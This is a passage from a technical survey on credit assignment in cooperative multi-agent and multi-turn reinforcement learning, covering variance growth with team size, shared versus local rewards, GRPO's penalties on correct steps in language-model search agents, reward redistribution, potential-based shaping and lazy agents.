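A baseline that takes the teammates' actions into account can remove the dependence on $n$ from the bound. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that gives the least variance and tested it with five random seeds per task. In the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit, it raised the win rate on one map from zero to 90%. With 27 agents, it reduced the variance of the gradient's size by 40%. They conclude that the baseline helps more as teams grow, but the reduction was larger on a map with three agents, where the standard deviation of the gradient's size fell by two thirds.

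Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, directly measured how the variance of the gradient estimate grows with team size. In their congestion game, each agent assigns one unit of demand to one of several resources, and all agents share the cost of overloading. The game is simple enough to compute the true gradient. The variance of the ordinary estimate around it rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to 5,700 with 1,500, so a team 300 times as large had about 640 times the variance.

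An all-or-nothing reward can be far worse. Suppose that $n$ agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and the team scores 1 only if all of them choose 1. Without a baseline, a learner changes nothing after a score of 0, so it takes a useful step in only one trial in $2^n$. That is one in 1,024 for ten agents and about one in a million for twenty. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, use a similar game to argue that the chance of a step in the right direction falls exponentially with team size. (Their version also rewards the team when all choose 0. That makes the true gradient zero by symmetry, so no direction is right, but requiring all 1s preserves the point.)

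### How much a team score can reveal

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit that applies to every learner that sees only the team's score, including any that could learn more from each score than a policy gradient does. In their game, each of $n$ agents has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and a coin flip decides beforehand which is which. In each trial all the agents act once, and the learner receives the average of their rewards.

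The proof counts the policies that a learner could end up with. The average can take only $n+1$ values, so after $m$ trials there are at most $(n+1)^m$ possible sequences of scores. A learner that makes no random choices turns each sequence into one policy, which leaves at most $(n+1)^m$ policies within its reach. Any fixed policy is right for about half the agents. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its mean, the chance that it is right for 90% of them is at most $e^{-0.32n}$. The chance that even one reachable policy is that good is therefore at most

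$$(n+1)^m\,e^{-0.32n}$$

If this is below 1/4, the learner fails in most games of this kind. Solving for $m$ gives the number of trials it needs:

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{0.32\,n+\log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

Bagnell and Ng extend the argument to learners that make random choices. A score with $n+1$ possible values carries at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits of information, while the learner needs a number of bits proportional to $n$.

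The paper's example is a city of 100,000 traffic lights, where learning from total traffic flow might take on the order of 100,000 days. The formula gives only about 2,800 days; the informal figure is higher because it leaves out the constant and the logarithm. But 2,800 is a minimum for the hardest games, and a policy-gradient learner may need many more. In the coin-flipping team with 100,000 agents, averaging the noise down to the size of the signal would take 99,999 trials.

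If the learner saw local rewards, meaning what each agent's own part earned, two trials would be enough to find each agent's better action in Bagnell and Ng's game. Every agent would try one action and then the other, and all of them would learn at the same time. For tasks with several steps and some randomness, Bagnell and Ng prove that the number of trials need only grow with $\log n$. The chance of a bad estimate for any one agent falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a few more trials keep the estimates accurate for many more agents. The proof requires that each agent's situation depend on only a few known neighbours, and that exploration cover every local situation often enough.

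In one demonstration, 400 agents each had a right action that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and a wrong one that did so with probability 0.2. One learner estimated each agent's rewards from the team score by least squares, while another saw the local rewards. The learner with local rewards did better, and a policy-gradient method using the team score did much worse than both. An agent that chooses the right action adds 0.6 to the summed reward on average, but chance gives that sum a standard deviation of 8. By a rough calculation, separating one agent's two actions by two standard errors takes around 3,000 trials with the team score and about 7 with the local reward.

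Bagnell and Ng also simulated a ring of computers in which a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed, and each agent decides when to reboot its own machine. A policy-gradient learner that used only rewards from its neighbourhood needed about the same number of examples at every team size tested, up to more than 100 agents. When it used the whole team's reward instead, the number needed rose roughly in proportion to team size.

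### When a smaller team does better

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, argue that having a few teammates helps an agent learn, but having too many hurts its learning. In their teams, each agent receives the average of all the members' rewards. If they are right, sharing a reward does more than add noise, because with noise alone an agent would always learn best without teammates.

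Their simplest environment has four states. Visiting the first turns on a switch and gives no reward. Visiting the second gives a reward of 1 if the switch is on, then turns it off. The other two do nothing. An agent on its own never receives a reward when it visits the first state, so it has trouble learning that the visit is worthwhile. When a teammate is collecting rewards in the second state, the agent often receives a share of them while it is in the first.

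Radke and colleagues ran 50 trials of 1,000 episodes with Q-learning agents. A lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%, although about a third of all moves were random. Larger teams gained less from each added member. In these teams, the agents' stored values for different actions moved closer together, and the agents visited the switch too often and the state that gave the reward too rarely.

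The researchers found a similar pattern in two larger environments. In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, which earns no reward. Over ten runs of 160 million steps per team size, teams of two and four earned the most. In the four-agent team examined closely, two agents cleaned different parts of the river while the other two picked apples. With six agents, three cleaned, two of them on the same stretch. In Neural MMO, where agents gather food and water and need both, a lone agent earned no reward. Teams of two to four did best, and larger ones did worse.

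Neither result isolates the effect of credit assignment. A larger team divides the same orchard among more agents, and in Neural MMO the members of larger teams got in each other's way.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because crowding cannot occur in it. Agents meet in pairs, and each can give up 1 point to give the other 5. Without teams, they learned never to cooperate. When each agent had one teammate, whom it met only 3% of the time, agents learned to cooperate with non-teammates too. When 30 agents shared a reward, they behaved almost randomly and earned close to 2 points each, compared with 4 for full cooperation. Their stored values for the two choices were nearly equal, as expected if each agent's own choice hardly affected its reward.

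Radke and colleagues explain the decline by the law of large numbers. The average of many rewards barely varies, so it carries little information about what any member did. For independent rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is $\sigma^2/n$. (Their appendix has $\sigma^2/\sqrt{n}$, but both go to zero as $n$ grows.) Multiplying the reward by $n$ would more than restore the variance, but each agent still accounts for only $1/n$ of it under any rescaling.

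### Filtering out the teammates

Sometimes each agent does have a reward of its own but observes only the team's total. Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, have each agent estimate its own share. The agent models the team's reward at step $t$ as

$$g_t=r(s_t)+b_t,\qquad b_{t+1}=b_t+z_t$$

where $r(s_t)$ is its own reward in its current state, $b_t$ is whatever everyone else adds, and $z_t$ is a random change with an average of zero. If $b_t$ changes slowly, a sudden jump in the total mostly reflects the agent's own move. When the total goes from 130 to 150 as the agent steps onto a new square, that square is probably worth about 20 more than the last one. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities through noisy measurements, combines all such comparisons without storing the history. The agent then applies ordinary Q-learning to the estimated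 $r$.

Chang and colleagues first tested a single agent on a 5 × 5 grid with a drifting amount added to its reward. The observed reward reached 250, although no move was worth more than 20. The filter recovered the differences between squares. Its estimates were all about 4 points too low, but a constant error does not change which policy is best.

The researchers then put ten agents on the grid. The agents could not interfere with one another, but each received the sum of all ten rewards. Most of the filtering agents quickly found the best policy, while three settled on a slightly worse one, mainly because of the exploration rate. About half of the ordinary Q-learners found the best policy early on, but their own earnings dropped sharply when the others found it too. The researchers wrote that this change caused the early learners to "unlearn" their good behaviour.

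This is an unusually clear case of unlearning, though the evidence is one run that Chang and colleagues describe as typical. The agents could not interfere with each other, so a policy that earned well early in training would have earned just as much later, and the fall must have come from changes in the early learners' own policies. The likely cause is the size of the disturbance from teammates' rewards. An agent on the best route collects 20 points every five steps. Nine such teammates add an average of 36 points per step to the shared reward, with a standard deviation of about 24 if their timing is unrelated. Before they learned, they added close to nothing. An ordinary Q-learner credits each burst of reward to the action it has just taken.

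In a harder test, eight mobile relay nodes on a 4 × 4 grid had to keep two moving transmitters connected to a fixed receiver. Each node could see only the neighbouring squares, and the reward measured the whole network's performance. Over ten runs, agents that filtered the reward did better on average than agents that didn't, even though the model assumes additive effects and connections through a chain of relays aren't additive.

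The filter also assumes that an agent's contribution arrives immediately and depends only on its own state. If an agent cleans a river and its teammates later get more apples as a result, the extra reward appears in $b_t$, and the filter removes it along with the noise.

### When local rewards are missing or misleading

Many tasks have no local rewards to recover. For example, a team of language models that submits one answer gets one score for it. If the team succeeds only when every agent acts well, that score can't be split into individual contributions that add up to it.

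Where local rewards exist, they can pull agents away from what the team needs. An agent in Cleanup that learned only from the apples it picked would have little reason to clean the river. In the four-state environment, two agents do best when one stays at the switch, where it earns nothing itself. In these cases, replacing the shared reward with local ones would reduce the noise but introduce a bias. Bagnell and Ng raise the same concern about their ring of computers, where the learner that used neighbourhood rewards was faster but was not guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole network.

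Their proof of logarithmic growth doesn't have this weakness, because the learner uses local rewards only to estimate how each part of the system behaves. It then looks for the policy with the highest total reward. This approach needs fewer trials but can require a lot of computation.

A more limited step is to omit only the rewards that an agent cannot influence. Those rewards are unrelated to the agent's action, so its average update stays correct without them. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on the resulting fall in variance, and this bound is higher when the omitted rewards vary more. Omitting rewards helps most when each agent affects only a few others, and doesn't help at all when every agent affects every reward.

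Engineers sometimes know enough about a system to build a local signal themselves. Yang and Liu start from a mathematical model that gives an efficient state for the whole system, such as a balanced load across servers. Each agent's signal combines the usual advantage with a measure of whether its action moved the system towards that state. In the congestion game, the variance of this extra signal levelled off at about 2 with 100 or more agents.

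Yang and Liu also tested the method on scheduling jobs in a data centre, where scores are negative and values closer to zero are better. With two agents, it did about as well as two standard policy-gradient methods. With ten, it scored −9.7, while the standard methods both scored roughly −29 despite training for 2.5 times as many episodes. Part of that advantage may come from the knowledge built into the model, not just from lower noise. With 1,500 agents, the method slightly outperformed a central scheduler that could see every server (−10.41 against −10.66). The method needs a model whose recommendations point in the right direction, and Yang and Liu acknowledge that tasks without one will need another form of guidance.

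## How does a delayed reward punish steps that were correct?

Chang and colleagues' filter discards any reward that arrives late. By contrast, training for language-model agents usually gives the final score to every step of the episode. A failure then lowers the probability of all the steps before it, including the correct ones, and a success reinforces steps that contributed nothing.

### One late error

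Suppose an agent must find where a film's director was born. It runs three good searches and then names the wrong town. Half of the attempts in its GRPO group succeeded, so the failed attempt gets an advantage of −1. The table compares this advantage with how much each step changed the agent's chance of success.

| Step | Chance of success before and after | Change | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
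| Finds the film | 0.50 to 0.60 | +0.10 | −1 |
| Finds the director | 0.60 to 0.75 | +0.15 | −1 |
| Finds a biography | 0.75 to 0.90 | +0.15 | −1 |
| Names the wrong town | 0.90 to 0 | −0.90 | −1 |

With the right town, all four steps would have received +1, and so would any pointless search the agent had made along the way.

Correct early steps are punished most often, because more can go wrong after them. In this example, a correct first search is still followed by failure 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a correct third search. The signal is noisy rather than biased. A correct first search receives an average reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, so its probability should rise over many attempts.

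A good recovery from a poor start fares worse. Suppose a bad first search lowers the chance of success to 0.2 and a clever second one raises it to 0.4. GRPO still subtracts the group's average of 0.5 from the outcome and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5, so the clever search gets −0.2 on average. The average over everything the agent might do at that point is −0.6, so the average update still favours the clever search, but only because the alternatives are penalised more. A language model rarely reaches exactly the same situation twice, so training may penalise the recovery without ever sampling those alternatives.

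### Search agents that stopped making sense

In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GRPO penalises good steps. They trained three small language models to answer questions with a search engine. Each model made five attempts per question. Each attempt could include up to four searches and was scored by the word overlap between its answer and the correct one.

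To judge the searches without human labels, they pooled the documents retrieved by the best attempts at each question, provided those attempts scored at least 0.7. A search with a negative advantage counted as likely correct if every document it returned was in this pool. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of the penalised searches were likely correct by this measure. The share was higher in the early rounds, as the film example would suggest.

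The test is imperfect, but it probably doesn't overstate the problem. Human annotators rated 89 of 100 passing searches as helpful, and a language model judge rated 83% of passing searches as helpful. It also rated as helpful 17% of searches that returned no pooled documents. If the judge's rates hold for penalised searches, at least 46% of them were helpful.

Standard GRPO eventually ruined the models' ability to write. Their output turned into a mixture of letters and stray symbols, then into endless repetition of a single word or character. Wu and colleagues record a collapse when the training reward, after reaching 98% of its peak, stays below 80% of that peak for five steps in a row. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 58 of 205 and Llama-3.2-3B at step 40. As the models declined, the randomness of their word choices rose and then fell, and they assigned less and less probability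 to their own text.

Wu and colleagues suspect that penalties outweighed rewards. A penalty makes the model's text less likely without indicating what to write instead, and most of the text in a failed attempt is ordinary, coherent language. Rewards for successful attempts pull the model back towards such language, but negative advantages dominated for almost the whole of training. (GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the attempts in a group but not over their tokens, so long failures may have tipped the balance.)

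Their repair first shrinks the penalty on each search according to the share $c$ of its documents that are in the pool:

$$\tilde A = A\,(1-c)\quad\text{if } A<0$$

In the film example, a search with all its documents in the pool would go from −1 to 0, and a search with two of its three documents in the pool would go to −0.33. The wrong answer keeps its −1. A second change scales up the positive advantages at the answer step until their total matches that of the negative ones. A third puts the tag that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt, so that training no longer pushes the tag's probability up and down.

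The table shows the effect of adding the changes one at a time to Qwen2.5-7B. The score, out of 100, is the average word overlap on seven question sets.

| Training | Score | Nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.15 | Training collapsed |
| With the reasoning tag in the prompt | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| Also with smaller penalties for likely-correct searches | 56.25 | 6.66% |
| Also with balanced advantages at the answer | 56.70 | 0% |

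Correcting the credit of individual steps improved the answers but hardly affected the garbled language, which disappeared only when rewards and penalties balanced. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B, weakening the rewards brought the collapse back, which also supports the balance explanation. But the score of 49.15 comes from the last saved model before the collapse, so part of the later gain reflects longer training. Halving the penalty on every search, good or bad, already gave 55.1, and knowing which searches deserved the penalty added only about 1.6 points.

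All these runs trained single agents over many turns. The reward works the same way in a team where three agents each do one search and a fourth writes the answer, so a mistake by the fourth gives all four −1. If each agent has its own model, one weak agent could repeatedly cause penalties for teammates whose work was sound. The document test is harder to apply to teams because an agent that plans or reviews produces no list of documents to compare. It is not yet known whether a team's language would collapse in the same way.

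### Mistakes inside successful attempts

Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProAS*, looked at the opposite error. They compared each action with a map of valid moves built from earlier successes. In successful attempts by a small GRPO-trained model, 41.6% of actions were "unreasonable" in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 39.6% in an online shopping simulation. GRPO reinforced them all. (An action could also fail the test because the map was incomplete.)

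Such actions can do harm even when the attempt succeeds. Ding and colleagues had the model continue an ALFWorld task 50 times from one point. With the simulated room in the same state, the model succeeded in 82% of the continuations when the history was clean and 58% when it contained four unreasonable steps.

Their method sets the advantage of unreasonable actions in successful attempts to zero. In failed attempts, it redistributes the penalty. With $D_t$ the number of actions from step $t$ onwards that made no progress, and $\bar D$ the average of $D_t$ over the attempt,

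$$\tilde A_t=\frac{D_t}{\bar D}\,A\quad\text{if } A<0$$

This places the heaviest penalties on early steps. To justify that, Ding and colleagues went back to different points in one failed attempt, forbade the original action, and let the model try again. When the original attempt had 47 unproductive actions from that point on, including the forbidden one, the model succeeded in 24% of retries. When it had 4, the model never succeeded. But this count, $D_t$, never rises during an attempt, so the actions with high counts also came earliest. The test therefore can't separate the harm those actions did from the extra time the model had left to recover.

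The rule also doesn't remove the penalty from correct steps. In the film example, only the last step made no progress, so $D_t$ is 1 for every step and each keeps its −1. If a correct first step precedes three bad ones, the counts are 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the correct step's penalty grows to −1.33. This matters little in ALFWorld, where 93.1% of actions in failed attempts made no progress, but it would matter in a task where a single late error causes failure after correct steps. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the full method raised GRPO's success rate by up to 16.7 points.

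Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *C³*, worked at the level of tokens. They trained search agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that uses a critic, and ran a detector for malformed tool calls and repeated queries. Of the 63,511 tokens in the passages it marked, 29.07% had positive advantages. The correction reverses only these:

$$\tilde A=-c\,q\,A\quad\text{if the token is in a marked passage and } A>0$$

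Here $q$ is the severity of the fault and $c$ is the average probability the model gave to the tokens in the passage. The correction is stronger when the model was more confident in the bad habit. For example, with $c=0.8$ and $q=1$, an advantage of +0.5 becomes −0.4. All other advantages stay the same.

Adding the correction to PPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average share of exactly correct answers over seven question sets from 47.79% to 50.20%. With a variant of GRPO, the correction raised it by only 0.86 points. About two thirds of the gain under PPO came from one question set, 2Wiki, where the model scored 56.4% after ordinary PPO and about 67.9% after PPO with the correction. A model with only supervised training scored 64.1% on 2Wiki. If PPO started from that supervised model, as is usual, then ordinary PPO made the model unlearn part of what it could do, and correcting a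 minority of tokens prevented the loss.

### Dividing the final reward

The repairs so far adjust advantages after the learner has computed them. Reward redistribution acts earlier, by splitting the final reward across time steps and agents. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) does this with a neural network called AREL. One part of the network relates each agent's observations across time, and another relates the agents to each other. A later method, STAS, adds an approximation of each agent's Shapley value, which is the agent's average marginal contribution over the possible subteams.

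Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, build on both. If the team earns $R$ at the end of the episode, agent $i$ receives for step $t$

$$r_{i,t}=w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t}\;w^{\text{time}}_{t}\;R$$

The time weights sum to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights sum to 1 at each step, so the shares add up to $R$. If a football team earns a reward of 10, a pass with a time weight of 0.3 and an agent weight of 0.5 gives the passer 1.5.

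New rewards can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping is the standard way to avoid this. It assigns every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and pays a bonus for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When the discounted bonuses of an episode are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

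If final states have a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent's behaviour cannot affect that amount, so it shifts every policy's return equally and the best policy stays the best. The agent also can't gain by going in circles, because leaving a state cancels the bonus for entering it.

*Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version for several agents. Each agent can have its own potential, and the game keeps exactly the same Nash equilibria, including the bad ones, such as both agents playing b in the penalty game.

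If the potential in the film example is the chance of success and there is no discount, the three searches receive bonuses of +0.10, +0.15 and +0.15, and the wrong answer receives −0.90. These values match the changes in the table. But a learner that credits each step with all the rewards that follow it still gives the first search a total of −0.5. For such a learner, the potential is just another baseline. Shaping keeps the correct steps from being punished only if the learner gives more weight to rewards that follow soon after an action.

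Kapoor and colleagues present TAR² as a form of potential-based shaping, but their proof has a gap. The potential they use is

$$\Phi_i(s_t)=R\sum_{t'=0}^{t}w^{\text{agent}}_{i,t'}\,w^{\text{time}}_{t'}$$

This depends on the final reward and on the weights for the whole episode, so it isn't a function of the state. The bonuses add up to the agent's share of the team's reward, an amount the agent's behaviour can change. Suppose one policy earns the team 10 and gives the agent a 20% share, while another earns 8 and gives it 60%. TAR² adds the agent's share to the team reward, so the agent receives 12 under the first policy and 12.8 under the second. It therefore prefers the second policy, which is worse for the team. The guarantee would hold if each agent's percentage share were the same in every episode.

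Even so, TAR² reached higher returns than AREL, STAS and an equal split in all six tests by Kapoor and colleagues. The tests were three football tasks and three battle scenarios, with all rewards withheld until the end of the episode. AREL's performance fell sharply in some of the football tasks. TAR² became unstable when its shares no longer had to add up to the true reward.

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why shares that add up correctly aren't enough. As in Cleanup, an agent that learns only from its own share ignores how its actions change what its teammates earn later. In a one-step task nothing comes later, so the agents' updates in their method match the team's on average, but over longer episodes the two can diverge. The method learns rewards by comparing whole episodes with better and worse outcomes,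 and they derive a bound on the divergence, though only relative to the learned reward. The method had the highest average of those compared on 15 of 16 tasks.

### Agents removed before the reward arrives

Sometimes an agent leaves the episode before the team earns anything. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) call this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their game Dungeon Escape, five agents need a key that a dragon is carrying. One agent has to run into the dragon, which removes both from the game. A teammate can then take the key to the door, and the team earns a reward of 1.

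Suppose the team escapes 80% of the time after one agent sacrifices itself, and an agent that holds back escapes with the others 50% of the time. If each agent's record ends when it leaves the game, the sacrifice earns an average reward of 0 in that record, and holding back earns 0.5. This error is a bias, so averaging over more episodes doesn't remove it.

Agents trained with PPO escaped about half the time, when one of them happened to bump into the dragon. Their reward fell during training as they learned to avoid the dragon, because the team's success depended on these accidental collisions.

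The usual remedy keeps a removed agent in an absorbing state, a placeholder that lasts until the episode ends, so that the reward can still reach it. But the critic then has to process these placeholders, which slows learning. Cohen and colleagues' method, MA-POCA, uses a critic that accepts any number of agents. In its simplest form, the target for an agent's last action is

$$y_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma\,V(\text{observations of the agents still active})$$

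where $V$ is the critic's estimate of the team's future reward. The sacrifice now gets credit for what the survivors are likely to achieve.

Over ten runs per method, MA-POCA learned Dungeon Escape much faster than COMA, an earlier method with a joint critic. COMA used placeholders and eventually reached the best policy too, but PPO never did. PPO also fell short in two tasks where no agent left early, so missing credit may explain only part of its failure in Dungeon Escape.

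### A reward at every turn

Scoring each turn as it happens avoids the delay, but Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* that badly designed turn rewards can make a tool-using agent worse by up to 14 percentage points. They trained single agents to handle airline customer service. An action that exactly matched the reference solution earned 1.0, a lookup that changed nothing earned 0.3, and other changes to the database earned 0.1. If these rewards were simply added up, four lookups would earn more than one correct action.

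The training rule compared each turn's reward with the rewards from other attempts, then added the advantage from the final outcome. The 0.3 reward for a lookup became an advantage of only +0.05, and adding the outcome advantage lowered it to −0.65 on average. So the agent was still learning to avoid lookups that it needed.

The figure of 14 points compares two trained versions of a 30-billion-parameter model:

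| Training | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 58.0% |
| Standard GRPO, final score only | 54.0% |
| Turn-by-turn variant of GRPO, final score only | 68.0% |
| The same variant with the first set of turn rewards | 54.0% |
| The same variant with recalibrated turn rewards | 69.5% |

The model trained with turn rewards scored 4 points lower than the untrained model, a drop no larger than the one under standard GRPO without them. A smaller model lost 6.5 points. With 200 test runs per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so neither loss is conclusive on its own.

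The paper's abstract attributes the 14-point gap to misaligned advantages, but in the paper's own analysis they account for only 5% of it (0.7 points). A learning rate that was three times lower accounts for 70%, and updates on uninformative turns account for the remaining 25%. The result is still a reason for caution about turn rewards, but a much weaker one than the 14-point gap suggests.

To recalibrate the rewards, Modecrua and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of turn correlated with success. Lookups were equally common in successes and failures, so the researchers set their reward to zero. Lookups are still necessary, since an agent has to find a booking before it can cancel it. The final version also gave the outcome less weight. It beat training on the final score alone by 1.5 points for the larger model and 2.1 for the smaller, but both differences could be due to chance.

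Jian and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the effect of a correction depends on where it enters the training rule. When they fed the faults their detector found into training as turn or outcome rewards, performance did not consistently improve. Under PPO, a penalty for one turn also changes the returns of earlier turns, so penalizing a malformed tool call can lower the credit for a sound search before it.

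## Why does a shared reward sometimes strengthen the wrong agent?

Even an immediate reward can go to an agent that did nothing to earn it. This happens constantly under a shared reward and usually only adds noise. It does more lasting harm when agents can't see each other, or when one agent learns faster than its teammate and the teammate's clumsy attempts start to lose the team points.

### Reward for a teammate's work

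In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents in small mazes. Each agent sees only four squares ahead and two to either side. In a task called Fetch, the team earns 3 points when an agent picks up an object and 5 more when it brings the object back. An agent facing a wall may receive 5 points because its teammate has delivered an object out of its sight. Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward.

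If a teammate's deliveries are unrelated to what the agent does, they should eventually raise the values of all its actions equally. But a Q-learner updates an action's value only when it takes that action. Suppose an agent mostly turns on the spot, and its teammate begins to earn an average of 1 point per step. If we ignore future rewards, the stored value of turning climbs from 0 to 1. Walking would earn an extra 0.5, so its true value is 1.5, but its stored value is still 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent must try walking 11 times before the stored value of walking exceeds that of turning. If the agent chooses randomly among eight actions on one step in ten, that takes about 880 steps.

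### An agent that stops trying

An agent can also become lazy when the credit is accurate. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. Suppose the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker player with 10%. When the weaker player has the ball, a shot is worth 0.10 goals, while a pass that arrives 80% of the time is worth 0.24. The weaker player learns to pass and, without practice, never becomes a better shooter.

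Both averages are correct for the players' current skills, so a better credit rule would still favour the pass. The team loses whatever the weaker player might have learned. Sunehag and colleagues saw a similar failure when a single learner controlled both agents. It found a useful policy for one agent, but the second agent's exploration hindered the first and lowered the team's reward, so the second stayed idle.

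### Splitting the value between agents

To deal with spurious rewards, Sunehag and colleagues write the team's action value as a sum of one part per agent:

$$Q(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\approx\sum_i \tilde Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. Training fits only the sum of the parts to the team's reward. After each step, it compares the sum with the reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and adjusts all the parts to reduce the difference. An agent about to deliver an object can see the drop-off point, so its part can predict the 5 points. When the points arrive, the difference is then small, and the teammate's part barely changes. An independent learner would have to predict all 5 points from its own observations.

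In Fetch, one agent's part of the sum rose sharply just before it made a delivery, while the other's stayed fairly flat. After training, each agent can act alone by maximising its own part, because that also maximises the sum.

In a comparison on seven maze tasks, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each, designs that split the value between agents did much better than independent learners or a central controller. But on a Fetch map with a single corridor, splitting the value did not prevent a lazy agent, probably because an untrained agent in the corridor blocks its teammate, so its lower value is accurate. The problem disappeared when both agents used the same network weights, since whatever one learned, the other could do too. Sharing weights caused trouble in another task, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

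*Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives what the additive fit learns. If all $n$ agents see the full state and choose their actions independently, agent $i$'s part is

$$\tilde Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}}\big[y(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})\big]-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf a}\big[y(s,\mathbf a)\big]+w_i(s)$$

where $y$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $\mathbf a_{-i}$ is the teammates' actions, and the terms $w_i$ sum to zero over the team. Only the first term depends on the agent's own action, and it is the same average over teammates' behaviour that causes action shadowing. In the penalty game with a penalty of −100 and random play, each agent values a at −20.1 and b at 10.6. The pair therefore chooses b, and the fit predicts a payoff of 21.1 where the true one is 2. Sunehag and colleagues suggest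 that their method eases the coordination problem Claus and Boutilier described, but it would not do so here.

The fit also depends on which actions the data contain. In a two-state example from the same analysis, the values grow without limit if the data come from random play and the discount factor is above 0.8. They stayed stable when the agents mostly followed their current policy.

### Bonuses for having an effect

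*Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) reports that lazy agents harm both exploration and exploitation when rewards are rare. If a team needs two agents to win and is rewarded only for winning, one idle agent can prevent the team from ever getting a reward. If the team does win occasionally, its active members may learn to work around the idle agent instead of cooperating with it.

To define laziness, Liu and colleagues divide the state into an internal part and an external part, such as the agents themselves and their opponents. An agent is fully lazy if its action has no causal effect on the next external state. To estimate the effect, they train a model $f$ that predicts this state, and compare its prediction for the action taken with its average prediction for the agent's other available actions:

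$$E_i=\operatorname{MSE}\Big(f(s,h,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}),\;\operatorname{mean}_{u\neq a_i} f(s,h,u,\mathbf a_{-i})\Big)$$

MSE is the mean squared difference, and $h$ is the history. One bonus rewards each agent's own effect, and another rewards the effect of the joint action. With these bonuses, Liu and colleagues' method outperformed the best earlier one on sparse-reward versions of StarCraft II and a football simulation.

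The bonuses reward any effect, including a harmful one. Kicking the ball out of play may change its position as much as a good pass does. Because the bonuses aren't differences in potential between states, they lack the guarantee that comes with potential-based shaping and could change which policy is best. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that laziness may involve more than failing to affect the external state, and that someone must first separate the external state from the internal state.

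### Blank answers from a language model

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two language-model agents take turns on maths problems. One plans and checks the work, and the other is supposed to do the reasoning. They share weights but have different instructions, and GRPO gives every turn the advantage calculated from the final answer.

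In one example, the problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent first returned a blank and then repeated the planner's answer. Sharing weights didn't prevent laziness, presumably because the different instructions let the same network behave differently in each role.

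Zhang and colleagues measured an agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to everything the agent had written in one turn and seeing how much the predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. Under ReMA's training, the planner's influence grew, while the reasoning agent's rose slightly and then fell almost to zero.

The effect on test scores is less clear. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems that could easily be chance. Averaged over seven problem sets, ReMA's training improved the pair at every model size, but a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO did better still:

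| Average score over seven problem sets | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 30.63 | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 42.62 | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent, GRPO | 45.70 | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two agents, repaired training | 48.07 | 58.43 | 62.49 |

ReMA's training reward dropped to zero after 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, and its training collapsed after only 20 steps with the smallest model.

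Zhang and colleagues blame the laziness partly on the training objective, which divides each attempt's updates by its number of turns. If one success takes two turns and another takes six, each turn of the shorter one gets three times as much weight. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied answers were consistently shorter, so dividing by turns would reinforce them more strongly.

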